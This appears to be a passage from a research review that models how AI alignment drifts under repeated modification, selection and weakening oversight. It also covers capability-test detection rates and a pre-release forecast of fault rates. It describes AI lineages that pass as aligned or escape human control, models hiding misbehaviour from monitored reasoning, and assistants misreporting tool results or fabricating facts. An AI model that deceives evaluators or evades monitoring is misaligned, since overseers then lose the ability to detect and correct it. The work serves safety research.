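Eicher's populations contain many competing models, but a company may have a single assistant that it fine-tunes repeatedly. Redwood Research has used toy models to examine whether an aligned system drifts into misalignment as it is repeatedly modified. A minimal model of this kind, with invented numbers, needs only three rates.

Suppose each modification has a 2% chance of making a sound assistant faulty, and a test catches 80% of these faults, after which the company undoes the change. The chance that a modification introduces a fault that the test misses is then e = 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. Suppose also that a faulty assistant becomes sound again with probability r at each later modification, because an audit finds the fault or because the new training happens to remove it. Over many modifications, the chance that the assistant is faulty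 approaches e/(e + r).

| | Faulty after 100 modifications | Faulty after 1,000 modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever removes a missed fault (r = 0) | 33% | 98% |
| The same, but half as many faults enter | 18% | 86% |
| An audit removes a missed fault with r = 0.01 | 22% | 29% |
| An audit removes a missed fault with r = 0.05 | 7% | 7% |
| The ordinary test gets a fresh 80% chance each time (r = 0.8) | 0.5% | 0.5% |

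If nothing removes old faults, the assistant eventually becomes faulty, and better testing or prevention only delays this. Even a weak audit limits how likely the assistant is to be faulty. Halving the rate at which faults enter is slightly better than a 1% audit over 100 modifications, but much worse over 1,000.

The last row uses the same test as the first and differs only in whether a fault that the test missed once can still be caught later. Repeating the test almost completely solves the problem if misses are random, but it doesn't help if the test misses the same faults every time. Anyone who predicts inevitable drift is therefore assuming that the test has this kind of blind spot.

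*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a similar race with an equation. In the equation, alignment improves through safety work and through what a model inherits from human data. It declines in proportion to the measurability gap, roughly the part of an AI system's work that people cannot check. Safety work and capability progress draw on the same scarce human effort. The decline is faster when developers train on synthetic data or let AI systems verify each other. The equation is theoretical and comes with no estimates of the rates.

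Experiments find that safety declines when models train on their own output. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families through 500 steps of self-evolution under two training algorithms. The share of harmful requests that the models refused fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%.

Training can make a model less safe even when the data contains nothing harmful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined a coding model with 7 billion parameters that sets itself problems and learns from solving them. After reinforcement learning on these problems, the model behaved safely in 63.5% of tests. When the original model was instead fine-tuned on only the problems it had solved correctly, it behaved safely in 52.25%, so filtering for correct solutions did not protect it.

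*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with unmodified ones, in scenarios designed to provoke failures. The modified agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unmodified ones in 833 (24%). In 514 scenarios only the modified agent failed, and in 242 only the unmodified one did. Some of these differences will be due to chance, but they fit a model in which modification sometimes removes faults, so r is probably not zero.

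It is less clear how far such results can be extrapolated. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that a loss of 1% per generation compounds to about 40% after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This assumes that the loss never slows down. In the experiment with the three model families, refusal rates levelled off towards the end of the 500 steps, though *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* expects longer training to reduce safety further. The survey also cites work in which alignment holds until a threshold and then collapses. The data so far do not show whether safety will level off, decline steadily or fall suddenly.

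The survey's example suggests that the company should keep an early version of the coding assistant and compare every new version with it, as well as with the version just before. Suppose the assistant behaves safely on 95% of test prompts, and this rate falls by 1% of its value with each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two neighbouring versions, the company would need roughly 9,000 prompts for each. After ten versions, the rate is down to 86%, and a comparison with the original needs only about 160 prompts each for the same chance.

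### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Eicher's β and the audits above affect models that cannot respond to being tested. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds ways for models to avoid the test. It treats AI systems as lineages, or families of copies that share a heritable policy, and calls behaviour "aligned" if it helps people but reduces the system's own spread. People can restrict a system they judge to be unaligned, for example by limiting its deployment or computing resources. The system then loses a share of its next generation, called the penalty π.

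There are four types of system. A self-directed system puts all its resources into its own spread. A compliant system really does help people, which reduces its growth by a share c. A display system is self-directed but passes as aligned, at a cost of c_D, and an escape system spreads through channels that people don't control, at a cost of c_E. The evaluator misjudges self-directed and compliant systems with probability ε. The growth factors, relative to a system without costs or penalties, are:

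- self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- display: 1 − c_D
- escape: 1 − c_E

The type with the highest growth factor eventually dominates. Compliance grows faster than self-direction only if π is greater than c/(1 − 2ε + cε). It grows faster than both display and escape only if π is less than (min{c_D, c_E} − c)/(ε(1 − c)). The upper limit exists because the evaluator sometimes penalises compliant systems by mistake, while display and escape avoid the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore slows the growth of compliance relative to both.

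In Lo and Zhao's example, c and ε are both 0.10. Whatever the penalty, display lowers the growth factor by 0.15, to 0.85, and escape lowers it by 0.20, to 0.80. The table therefore shows only the two strategies whose growth factors change with the penalty. Compliance has the highest growth factor for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556.

| Penalty | Growth of self-directed systems | Growth of compliant systems | Type that wins |
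|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | Self-directed |
| 0.2 | 0.820 | 0.882 | Compliant |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.855 | Compliant |
| 0.6 | 0.460 | 0.846 | Display |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.810 | Display |

If the maker of the coding assistant discarded every line of development that failed its evaluation, its penalty would be close to 1. In the example, a penalty that high favours assistants that have learned what the evaluation tests for.

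The limits depend strongly on the evaluator's accuracy. If the error rate falls from 10% to below about 5.6%, the upper limit rises above 1, so even the harshest penalty favours compliance. At an error rate of 20%, only penalties between 0.16 and 0.28 favour compliance, and above about 27%, none do. Raising the cost of display from 0.15 to 0.20 would also remove the upper limit.

The result also assumes that display systems are never caught. Suppose the evaluator instead sees through the display 5% of the time, half as often as it wrongly penalises a compliant system. In the example, compliance then wins at every penalty above the lower limit. The upper limit therefore applies when honest systems are clearly more likely to be punished than systems that only appear honest. This can happen. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible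 in their written reasoning, and strong pressure led the models to hide it. Whether it happens depends on the evaluator, which a developer can test by planting both kinds of model.

### When the penalties end

In the second part of their argument, Lo and Zhao consider what happens once people stop controlling which systems spread. Compliance still puts a system at a disadvantage but no longer spares it a penalty. If that disadvantage reduces its numbers relative to a self-directed system by 5% per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8% of its starting level. In the model, earlier control affects how common each type is when control ends but not which type eventually becomes more common.

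Alignment can survive if people continue to favour it in other ways. All copies of a system share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. If people are more willing to restore systems that have helped them, helpful behaviour works as insurance against such a failure. Suppose this kind of failure occurs in 2% of generations, aligned copies have a 5% disadvantage in selection, and systems cannot recover without people. If people judge perfectly which systems to restore, selection favours a mixture in which 40% of copies behave in an aligned way. This falls to about 28% if people judge correctly 90% of the time. If they judge correctly less than about 78% of the time, selection favours no alignment at all.

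Lo and Zhao stress that these are conditions within a theory, not forecasts. The model does not include engineers who notice the decline and retrain the system. It also assumes that each type keeps its behaviour from one generation to the next, so overall behaviour changes only because some types grow faster than others.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, drop that assumption and let an agent learn from experience. The agent counts how often its environment has rewarded finishing the task and following a rule of conduct, and chooses between the two accordingly. Later training that rewards only the task gradually undoes this learning. Ignoring the agent's initial assumptions, an agent that has seen the rule rewarded in 80 of 100 cases follows it 80% of the time, and after 60 task-only cases this falls to 50%. If the same share came from 1,000 cases, the same drop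 would take 600 task-only cases. More experience therefore slows the decline, unless the agent forgets old cases.

The agent breaks the rule more often long before it reaches 50%. After 20 task-only cases, the agent with 100 earlier cases breaks it a third of the time instead of a fifth. Brennan and colleagues therefore also consider outright prohibitions, which later experience cannot weaken. The drawback is that experience cannot correct a mistaken prohibition either.

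The effects of training may not add up so predictably in language models. In the midtraining experiment with the fictional shipping clerk, a few conflicting examples outweighed a much larger amount of earlier training. Brennan and colleagues found that memory and training targets matter in small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. Until someone tests this, the maker of the coding assistant should not count on extensive early training to outweigh a bad reward later.

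### Where the models agree and where their assumptions decide

Three results suggest that better information helps more than greater pressure. In Eicher's simulation, a more accurate test raises true value, while greater selection pressure has little effect or slightly lowers it. In the drift calculation, repeating a test that cannot detect a fault does not help, but an occasional audit that can detect it permanently limits the damage. In Lo and Zhao's work, a few percentage points of accuracy can remove the danger of harsh penalties. A developer with money for one improvement should therefore probably spend it on finding out what the current evaluation misses.

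In the drift calculation, every modification is a risk, so a company should modify its assistant less often. In Eicher's simulation, by contrast, mutation supplies the alternatives that a better test can select. The two differ because the drift calculation makes repair a separate and usually rare event, while Eicher's program swaps beliefs at random and uses the test to select among the results.

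*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face, many of them fine-tuned from other models on the site. Traits such as the licence, language and task often stayed the same from parent to child, and when they did change, the changes mostly went in consistent directions. This supports the assumption that models inherit traits, but counts against the assumption that mutations are random. The evidence is only indirect, because a licence is a different kind of trait from a value or a habit.

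*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible designs, in which AI systems deliberately design their successors. In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise over time, but it concentrates on the highest level that the designs can reach under additional conditions, including an upper limit on fitness. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. Directed change can therefore make a fault spread faster than Eicher's random swaps would, provided that the fault increases fitness.

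Each of these models assumes a blind spot in testing and works out the consequences. Eicher gives deceptive and benign beliefs the same average signal. The drift calculation produces near-certain failure only if a missed fault stays invisible, and Lo and Zhao's upper limit requires that display goes unpunished. These models cannot be used to estimate how large the blind spot is in practice. A developer could measure it by planting a known fault in a small model, fine-tuning it and selecting among its descendants with the usual tests for several rounds, and counting how many still have the fault at the end.

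## When and how much to test as capabilities grow

The simulations so far treat a test as equally useful for every model that takes it. But tests that suit this year's coding assistant may be too easy for next year's. Suppose the assistant's maker now worries about a capability as well as a habit, because a later version might be able to break into computer networks. The company has promised to hold back any version that can do this without human help, so it needs to know how late its tests are likely to detect the capability.

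### What a set of tests reveals

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) puts danger on a single scale, y. For the coding assistant, level 2 might mean exploiting well-known bugs and level 5 breaking into a poorly defended network. The newest model's true level, y_t, rises over time, and nobody can observe it directly. The evaluator has tests for many levels, and its estimate, ŷ, is the highest level the model demonstrates on any of them.

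The model has no false alarms, so tests for levels above y_t never detect anything and the estimate is a lower bound. Tests for lower levels can still miss a capability that is there. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each level. Over a very small stretch of the scale with width du, they detect the capability with probability r(u)du. The estimate stays at or below ŷ only if every test between ŷ and y_t misses. Multiplying the probabilities of all these misses gives

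F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

A policy threshold y* is a level at which the company has promised to act, and it acts when the estimate reaches y*. The probability that the tests reveal the crossing is 1 − F(y*). The bias of the estimate is E[ŷ | y_t] − y_t, the average estimate minus the truth. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula gives a negative number because the estimate can only be too low. Below, "shortfall" means the size of this bias.

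If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the probability of detection is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)), and the average shortfall is (1 − exp(−k·y_t))/k, which quickly approaches 1/k as y_t grows. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the assistant has reached level 6. With k = 2, the company has an 86% chance of knowing that the assistant has crossed the threshold, and its estimate is too low by 0.5 on average. With k = 0.5, the chance is 39% and the average shortfall is 1.9.

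### Biased estimates and late alarms

The tests can fail by underestimating the danger or by showing too late that it has crossed the threshold. The detection lag is the time between the true crossing and the moment the estimate first reaches the threshold. Bova and colleagues illustrate both failures on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 and danger rising by 1 per time step. In the table, "strong" means a sensitivity of 2, "weak" means 0.5, and "almost none" means 0.1. The first two values reproduce the lags they report, and the other figures are calculated from their formulas using these sensitivities.

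| Tests | Shortfall at level 5 | Shortfall at level 10 | Chance of missing the crossing up to level 10 | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 | 0.5 | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Strong up to level 6, then almost none | 0.5 | 3.6 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 1.8 | 4.6 | 41% | 1.3 |
| Almost none up to level 6, then strong | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 1.4 |

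In the third row, the tests track the danger well until just after the threshold. The shortfall then grows to 3.6, so on average the company would believe that a level 10 model was at level 6.4. In the last row, the company almost always notices the crossing eventually, but the average estimate is only about 1 when the assistant reaches level 5, so the company would have had almost no warning and little time to prepare safeguards.

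The average detection lag can be misleading on its own. Weak tests that stop at level 6 have a shorter average lag (1.3) than weak tests at every level (1.6), although they are plainly worse. Stopping early turns some late detections into misses, which the average leaves out. Any report of a detection lag therefore needs to include the probability of missing the crossing.

### Uncertain progress and competition

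If evaluators knew exactly how dangerous the next model would be, they could put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. But they have to extrapolate from earlier estimates, which are usually too low. They then write the next tests for too low a level, so the next estimate is also too low. The error can grow quickly if danger follows an S-curve as general capability increases, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Evaluators who tracked the slow part successfully may trust the old trend for too long.

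Faster progress also makes the same amount of testing less sensitive. Suppose each time step allows a fixed amount of new testing, and danger starts to rise by 2 per step instead of 1. The tests then have to cover twice the range, which halves their sensitivity. If k falls from 2 to 1, the assistant is on average a full level above the threshold when the alarm sounds, instead of half a level.

Competition reduces testing, because a developer that expects a rival's release has a reason to keep evaluation short. In the simulation by Bova and colleagues, investment in new tests starts high and falls quickly as the rewards for releasing capable models grow. The early investment pays for tests at levels that no model has reached yet, so the shortfall shrinks at first. Once models outgrow these tests, a large shortfall opens just past the threshold, and the tests become very unlikely to detect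 the crossing. A good early record could therefore mislead people into thinking they understand the danger well.

Pressure to release can also make a correct warning useless. A company with a tight deadline may dismiss the first signs of danger as false alarms and spend its remaining effort justifying that decision. The detection lag would be short, but the company would still release the assistant.

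### Testing more often, testing harder or lowering the threshold

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to split a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe danger. Their formulas also allow a rough comparison of three ways to improve a testing programme.

In the model, test results persist, so repeating a test on the same assistant reveals nothing new. Testing more often only shortens the wait before the company tests a newer version. If the company tests once per time step, this wait adds about half a step to the average lag, and testing twice as often saves a quarter of a step. Doubling the tests' sensitivity saves a full step if k = 0.5 and a quarter of a step if k = 2. A company with weak tests should therefore improve them before running them more often.

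Only tests between y* and y_t affect the chance of detecting the crossing, so refining easier tests does not help. Above the threshold, extra sensitivity reduces the final chance of a miss by the same amount wherever the company adds it, provided the models reach that level. Adding it just above the threshold leads to earlier detection.

Lowering the threshold creates a safety margin. If level 5 is the highest danger the company can accept, and it wants a 95% chance that the alarm has sounded by then, it has to set the threshold ln(20)/k below that level. With strong tests this margin is 1.5, so the threshold should be 3.5. The alarm will then sound at about level 4 on average, and the company will hold back some versions that are still acceptable. With weak tests the margin would have to be 6, which would put the threshold below the bottom of the scale. Even a threshold at the bottom gives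 only a 92% chance. If there are almost no tests below level 6, lowering the threshold to 3.5 gives only a 14% chance. Lowering the threshold is therefore useful alongside good tests, but it makes up poorly for weak or missing ones.

All this assumes that the tests have no shared blind spots.

### What happens when the budget falls short

Harder tests usually cost more, which the first model leaves out. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds these costs and simulates how a limited budget affects the detection lag. Bova sets the budget as a fraction of the cost of a complete evaluation and does not predict how much developers or governments will actually invest.

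The data come from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models on tasks with known human completion times. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Bova assumes that horizons double about every seven months and simulates a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The chance of success falls with task length along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, whose slope Bova holds fixed. The cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the task takes a person twice as long.

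A complete evaluation covers every task length from those where the model succeeds 90% of the time to those where it succeeds 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. If difficulty x counts doublings of task length, the hardest task it can afford is

u = d · log₂(R·ln 2/(r·d) + 2^(b/d)),

where R is the budget, r is the number of tasks per unit of difficulty, b is the easiest task and d is the increase in difficulty that doubles the cost. In METR's data d is about 1. Suppose a complete evaluation spans six doublings of task length. Half the budget still covers five of them, because the last doubling costs about as much as all the others together. A tenth of the budget covers fewer than three, and the model then passes each remaining type of task more than half the time.

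A fixed budget would quickly fall short. The cost of a complete evaluation doubles whenever the time horizon does, so a budget that pays for a complete evaluation today would pay for only a tenth of one after about 23 months. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that the horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the budget would pay for only a tenth of an evaluation in less than a year.

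Bova compares two ways of estimating capability from the tasks that remain. The first fits a logistic curve to successes and failures and reads the time horizon from it, as METR does. The second, which represents common practice, adds up success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks. The threshold is a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days, and an equivalent score for the second method. In the simulations, the logistic method promptly detects that the threshold has been crossed, even with a much smaller budget. The weighted score does well only with nearly the full budget. With less money, it detects the crossing late, and it misses the crossing entirely more often as the budget shrinks.

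For example, suppose a benchmark has three groups of tasks worth 10, 15 and 20 points, and a dangerous model solves all of the first two groups and half of the third. It scores 35, so the company sets its threshold at 35. Without the hardest group, even a perfect model scores only 25 and can never reach the threshold. The logistic method can instead extrapolate from the tasks where the model sometimes fails.

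Bova recommends wider use of the logistic method, which seems sensible, but the method probably performs better in the simulation than it would in practice. The simulated models follow a logistic curve with a fixed slope, so the shape the method assumes is guaranteed to be right. In METR's real data, the slopes vary considerably.

Bova's simulated threshold of about 291 hours is also far beyond the range of today's tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent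 models' horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models changed less. A 20% error is only about two months of progress at Bova's growth rate, but an extrapolation over four doublings could be wrong by much more.

### When AI systems help to build the oversight

In both models, people decide how good the tests are. But AI systems increasingly help build and check their successors, so the quality of oversight may depend on how earlier systems behaved. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a dynamical model of this process, a set of equations for how several quantities affect one another over time.

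The model divides AI work on building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is "uncooperative" if a later, more mature audit would flag it and if it tends to produce successors with the same tendency. The main variables are:

- q_u and q_c, the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI work, which add up to 1
- q_h, the amount of human work relative to AI work, which shrinks as AI work grows
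- b and s, the stocks of known problems that developers have not yet fixed and have fixed
- e, the stock of problems that escape monitoring

Monitoring covers a fraction O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e) of uncooperative behaviour. Only fixed problems reduce it, so the fraction that developers actually suppress is O_fix = s/(b + s + e). New uncooperative work is

F_u = (1 − O_fix)(k_cu·q_c + k_hu·q_h + k_uu·q_u).

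The first two terms are "leakage", which is uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI systems and people produce by accident. The third is the reproduction of uncooperative work by itself. If F is all new work, the uncooperative share changes according to

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u),

where γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. The stocks follow

b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b, s′ = ρb − s and e′ = F_e/F − e.

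Here ρ is the rate at which developers fix known problems. People and cooperative AI systems supply new monitoring, F_m. New evasion, F_e, has one part that grows with uncooperative work and another that grows with automation, because larger and faster systems are harder to monitor even when they hide nothing.

These equations contain two self-reinforcing loops. Cooperative systems improve monitoring, which leads to more fixes and more cooperative successors. Uncooperative systems add to evasion, which weakens monitoring, so more of their successors go uncorrected. The primes mean change per unit of growth in AI work, not per month. Faster growth therefore produces the same path in less time, unless it also changes the amount of monitoring per unit of growth.

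### When oversight holds and when it decays

With EleutherAI's central values, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

The rise comes mostly from people doing less of the work. At the start, human work is five times AI work, and uncooperative systems' own reproduction makes up only about 12% of the inflow of uncooperative work before fixes, compared with about 84% at the 25% level. Developers begin by suppressing 28% of uncooperative behaviour. Once human work is negligible, they would need to suppress about 39% under the equations to hold the share at 10%, but on the central path suppression falls to about 19%.

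The next table lists the main parameters, what single change would keep the share below 10%, and where each value comes from.

| Parameter | Central value | Change that is enough by itself | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial uncooperative share | 5% | None; the long-run share stays the same | An observed rate of 2.5%, from audits by Google DeepMind and OpenAI's monitors, divided by assumed coverage |
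| Monitoring coverage at the start, O_obs | 50% | About three times as much monitoring effort | Weak evidence from monitoring experiments and cybersecurity; plausible range 30% to 90% |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | About six times faster | Falling misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic model cards |
| Leakage from cooperative AI, k_cu | 0.062 | About half | An assumption that today's share is stable and that AI leaks as much as people do |
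| Self-reproduction, k_uu | 1 | Below 0.7 | A choice: uncooperative work reproduces as well as cooperative work |
| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | About 0.7, if automation also adds proportionately less opacity | A choice, with no strong reason for this value |

More monitoring helps more than faster fixing because developers can only fix what they have observed. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%. EleutherAI concludes that safety needs roughly three times as much investment, but that estimate depends heavily on values in the table that have little data behind them. The model also counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the long-run share is about 1.5%. In *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI identifies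 the most important thing to understand as the shift towards misbehaviour that spreads without human help.

To allow for this uncertainty, EleutherAI also drew seven parameters at random from wide ranges. In 35% of the simulated futures, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. Observed misbehaviour at the point when AI work equalled human work was a moderately useful signal. If it was no higher than today, 60% of futures ended well, compared with 29% if it was higher. But every future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and the observed misbehaviour in the two stayed within two percentage points, so a clean record could never prove that oversight was working.

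A sudden failure would be easier to see than a gradual one. If leakage jumps, observed misbehaviour rises at first because the new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of avoiding detection. Correcting the problem would still be hard. With leakage at 0.9, developers would need to make both monitoring and fixing 30 times as productive to hold the share at just over 10%.

### Measuring what the tests missed

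The three models rest on very different amounts of data. Bova and colleagues chose illustrative values for all their sensitivities, thresholds and growth rates. They considered using published evaluations from METR and Apollo Research, but these report success rates, not how often a test misses a capability the system has. Bova's later paper uses METR's data to estimate how fast time horizons grow and how much tasks cost, but the budgets and the threshold are the modellers' choices. In EleutherAI's model, the most influential parameters are among the least certain.

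EleutherAI proposes running new audits on old models to find out how much misbehaviour earlier audits missed. If new audits of the same model keep finding more misbehaviour but the results eventually level off, the final figure is an estimate of the total. Comparing the original result with that estimate gives the coverage at the time. The same method could help estimate the sensitivity r(y) for dangerous capabilities, though only after a delay.

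Anthropic's model cards offer some early support. When the company retested the same models with newer versions of its audit, their misbehaviour scores tended to rise. However, the AI judge also changed from card to card, so part of the rise could come from stricter scoring or false alarms, which EleutherAI's model leaves out. The maker of the coding assistant could separate these effects by keeping every old version of the assistant, along with its tests and a sample of its working environments, and having the old and new judges score the same answers.

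## Predicting behaviour before release by replaying real conversations

Tests for dangerous capabilities estimate what a model can do. The maker of the coding assistant also needs to know how often it will delete a unit test in ordinary use, which deliberately difficult tasks can't measure. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, estimates such rates before release by replaying real conversations and having the new model write the responses.

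The method models a single stage, wide use, and assumes that users will keep asking for roughly the same things.

### Five steps from old conversations to a checked forecast

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest. The paper calls this opening a prefix.
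2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new faults to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each fault, and records how often the grader flags it. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

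If the coding assistant deletes a unit test in 40 of 100,000 regenerated replies, the forecast rate is 40 per 100,000. An ordinary test score has to be converted into a forecast rate, because the test's prompts are much harder than typical requests.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user would react. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

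The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excludes business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat. The researchers removed identifying information and tracked 20 categories of fault, with a GPT-5 model grading every reply. Eleven categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model has not done.

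### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The difference is smaller over all 27 comparisons, where deployment simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

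The five extra correct predictions come from only two categories. Three are about extremism, where the older test found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a direction. The other two are about help with violent wrongdoing. Extremism is also so rare that GPT-5.1's real rate of 2 per 100,000 replies corresponds to about four flagged replies in a sample of 200,000. Finding no failures is a weakness of the older test, but the 13 comparisons don't show that replay is better in general.

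Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecast rates with the actual rates after release and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

The high correlation is weak evidence that the forecasts are good, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any method that reflects this will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

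### No overall gain over the last release's rates

Before looking at the results, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than using GPT-5.2's real rates as the prediction. The data did not support it. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 for six of the 20 categories.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
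| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in the first row almost exactly. Its worst failure is in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate, it implied a large fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

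The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of faults. If θ is the real rate, p the forecast and b the old rate, all of them small, the extra loss from using the forecast instead of the old rate is approximately

θ · ln(b/p) + p − b.

In units of one per 100,000, this gives +56 for calculator hacking, +99 for fabricated facts and −97 for misreported tool results, where a positive value means the old rate did better. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts adds more than the 21-fold error because fabricated facts are about nine times as common. The total over all 20 categories is about +65, so the old rates did slightly better overall, but these three categories account for most of that total.

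The researchers tested the difference by calculating how often a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur if the sign of each category's difference were random. This would happen 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the hypothesis.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Williams and colleagues report that it predicted the new rates more accurately than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly unavoidable, since the old rate is already a good prediction when little changes. The pattern is also of limited help to a developer, who learns only after release which categories changed a lot.

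### What "outcome-blinded" covers

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", which is a weaker claim than saying the forecasts came before the release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They checked the new forecasts against conversations from 12 to 26 March, so the outcomes already existed, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

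The team was blinded to the measured rates, so it could not adjust the forecasts to match them. The update also left the categories, the measurement period and the statistical tests unchanged. But the final forecasts came from a pipeline that did not exist when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4, so they could not have informed that decision.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other, a copying error, had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The next table gives the p-values at each stage, where smaller values mean stronger evidence that the simulation was better.

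| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First version, registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated version, registered with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Updated version, after correcting the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The updated ones probably do beat Challenging Prompts, but the researchers caution against treating the value of 0.047 as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections. A stronger test would be to freeze the improved pipeline and apply it to a later model before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are not such a test, because the team made them retrospectively.

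### Wrong environment or changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by repeating the GPT-5.4 simulation on conversations from its own release. Since these conversations come from the same release as the real rate, any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the environment or from chance. If the simulated rate changes when GPT-5.2's conversations are used instead, the change must come from the conversation prefixes.

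Suppose the coding assistant deletes unit tests in 30 of 100,000 real replies. The simulation produces 10 deletions per 100,000 replies on the new version's conversations and 8 on the old version's. The environment then accounts for a factor of 30/10 = 3 and the changed conversations for a factor of 10/8 = 1.25, which multiply to the full error of 3.75. The two errors can also cancel. If the old conversations had given a forecast of 30, it would have matched the real count because the two sources would have caused threefold errors in opposite directions.

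For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Chance can't explain the failure on calculator hacking. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies, while the later real rate would have produced about 70.

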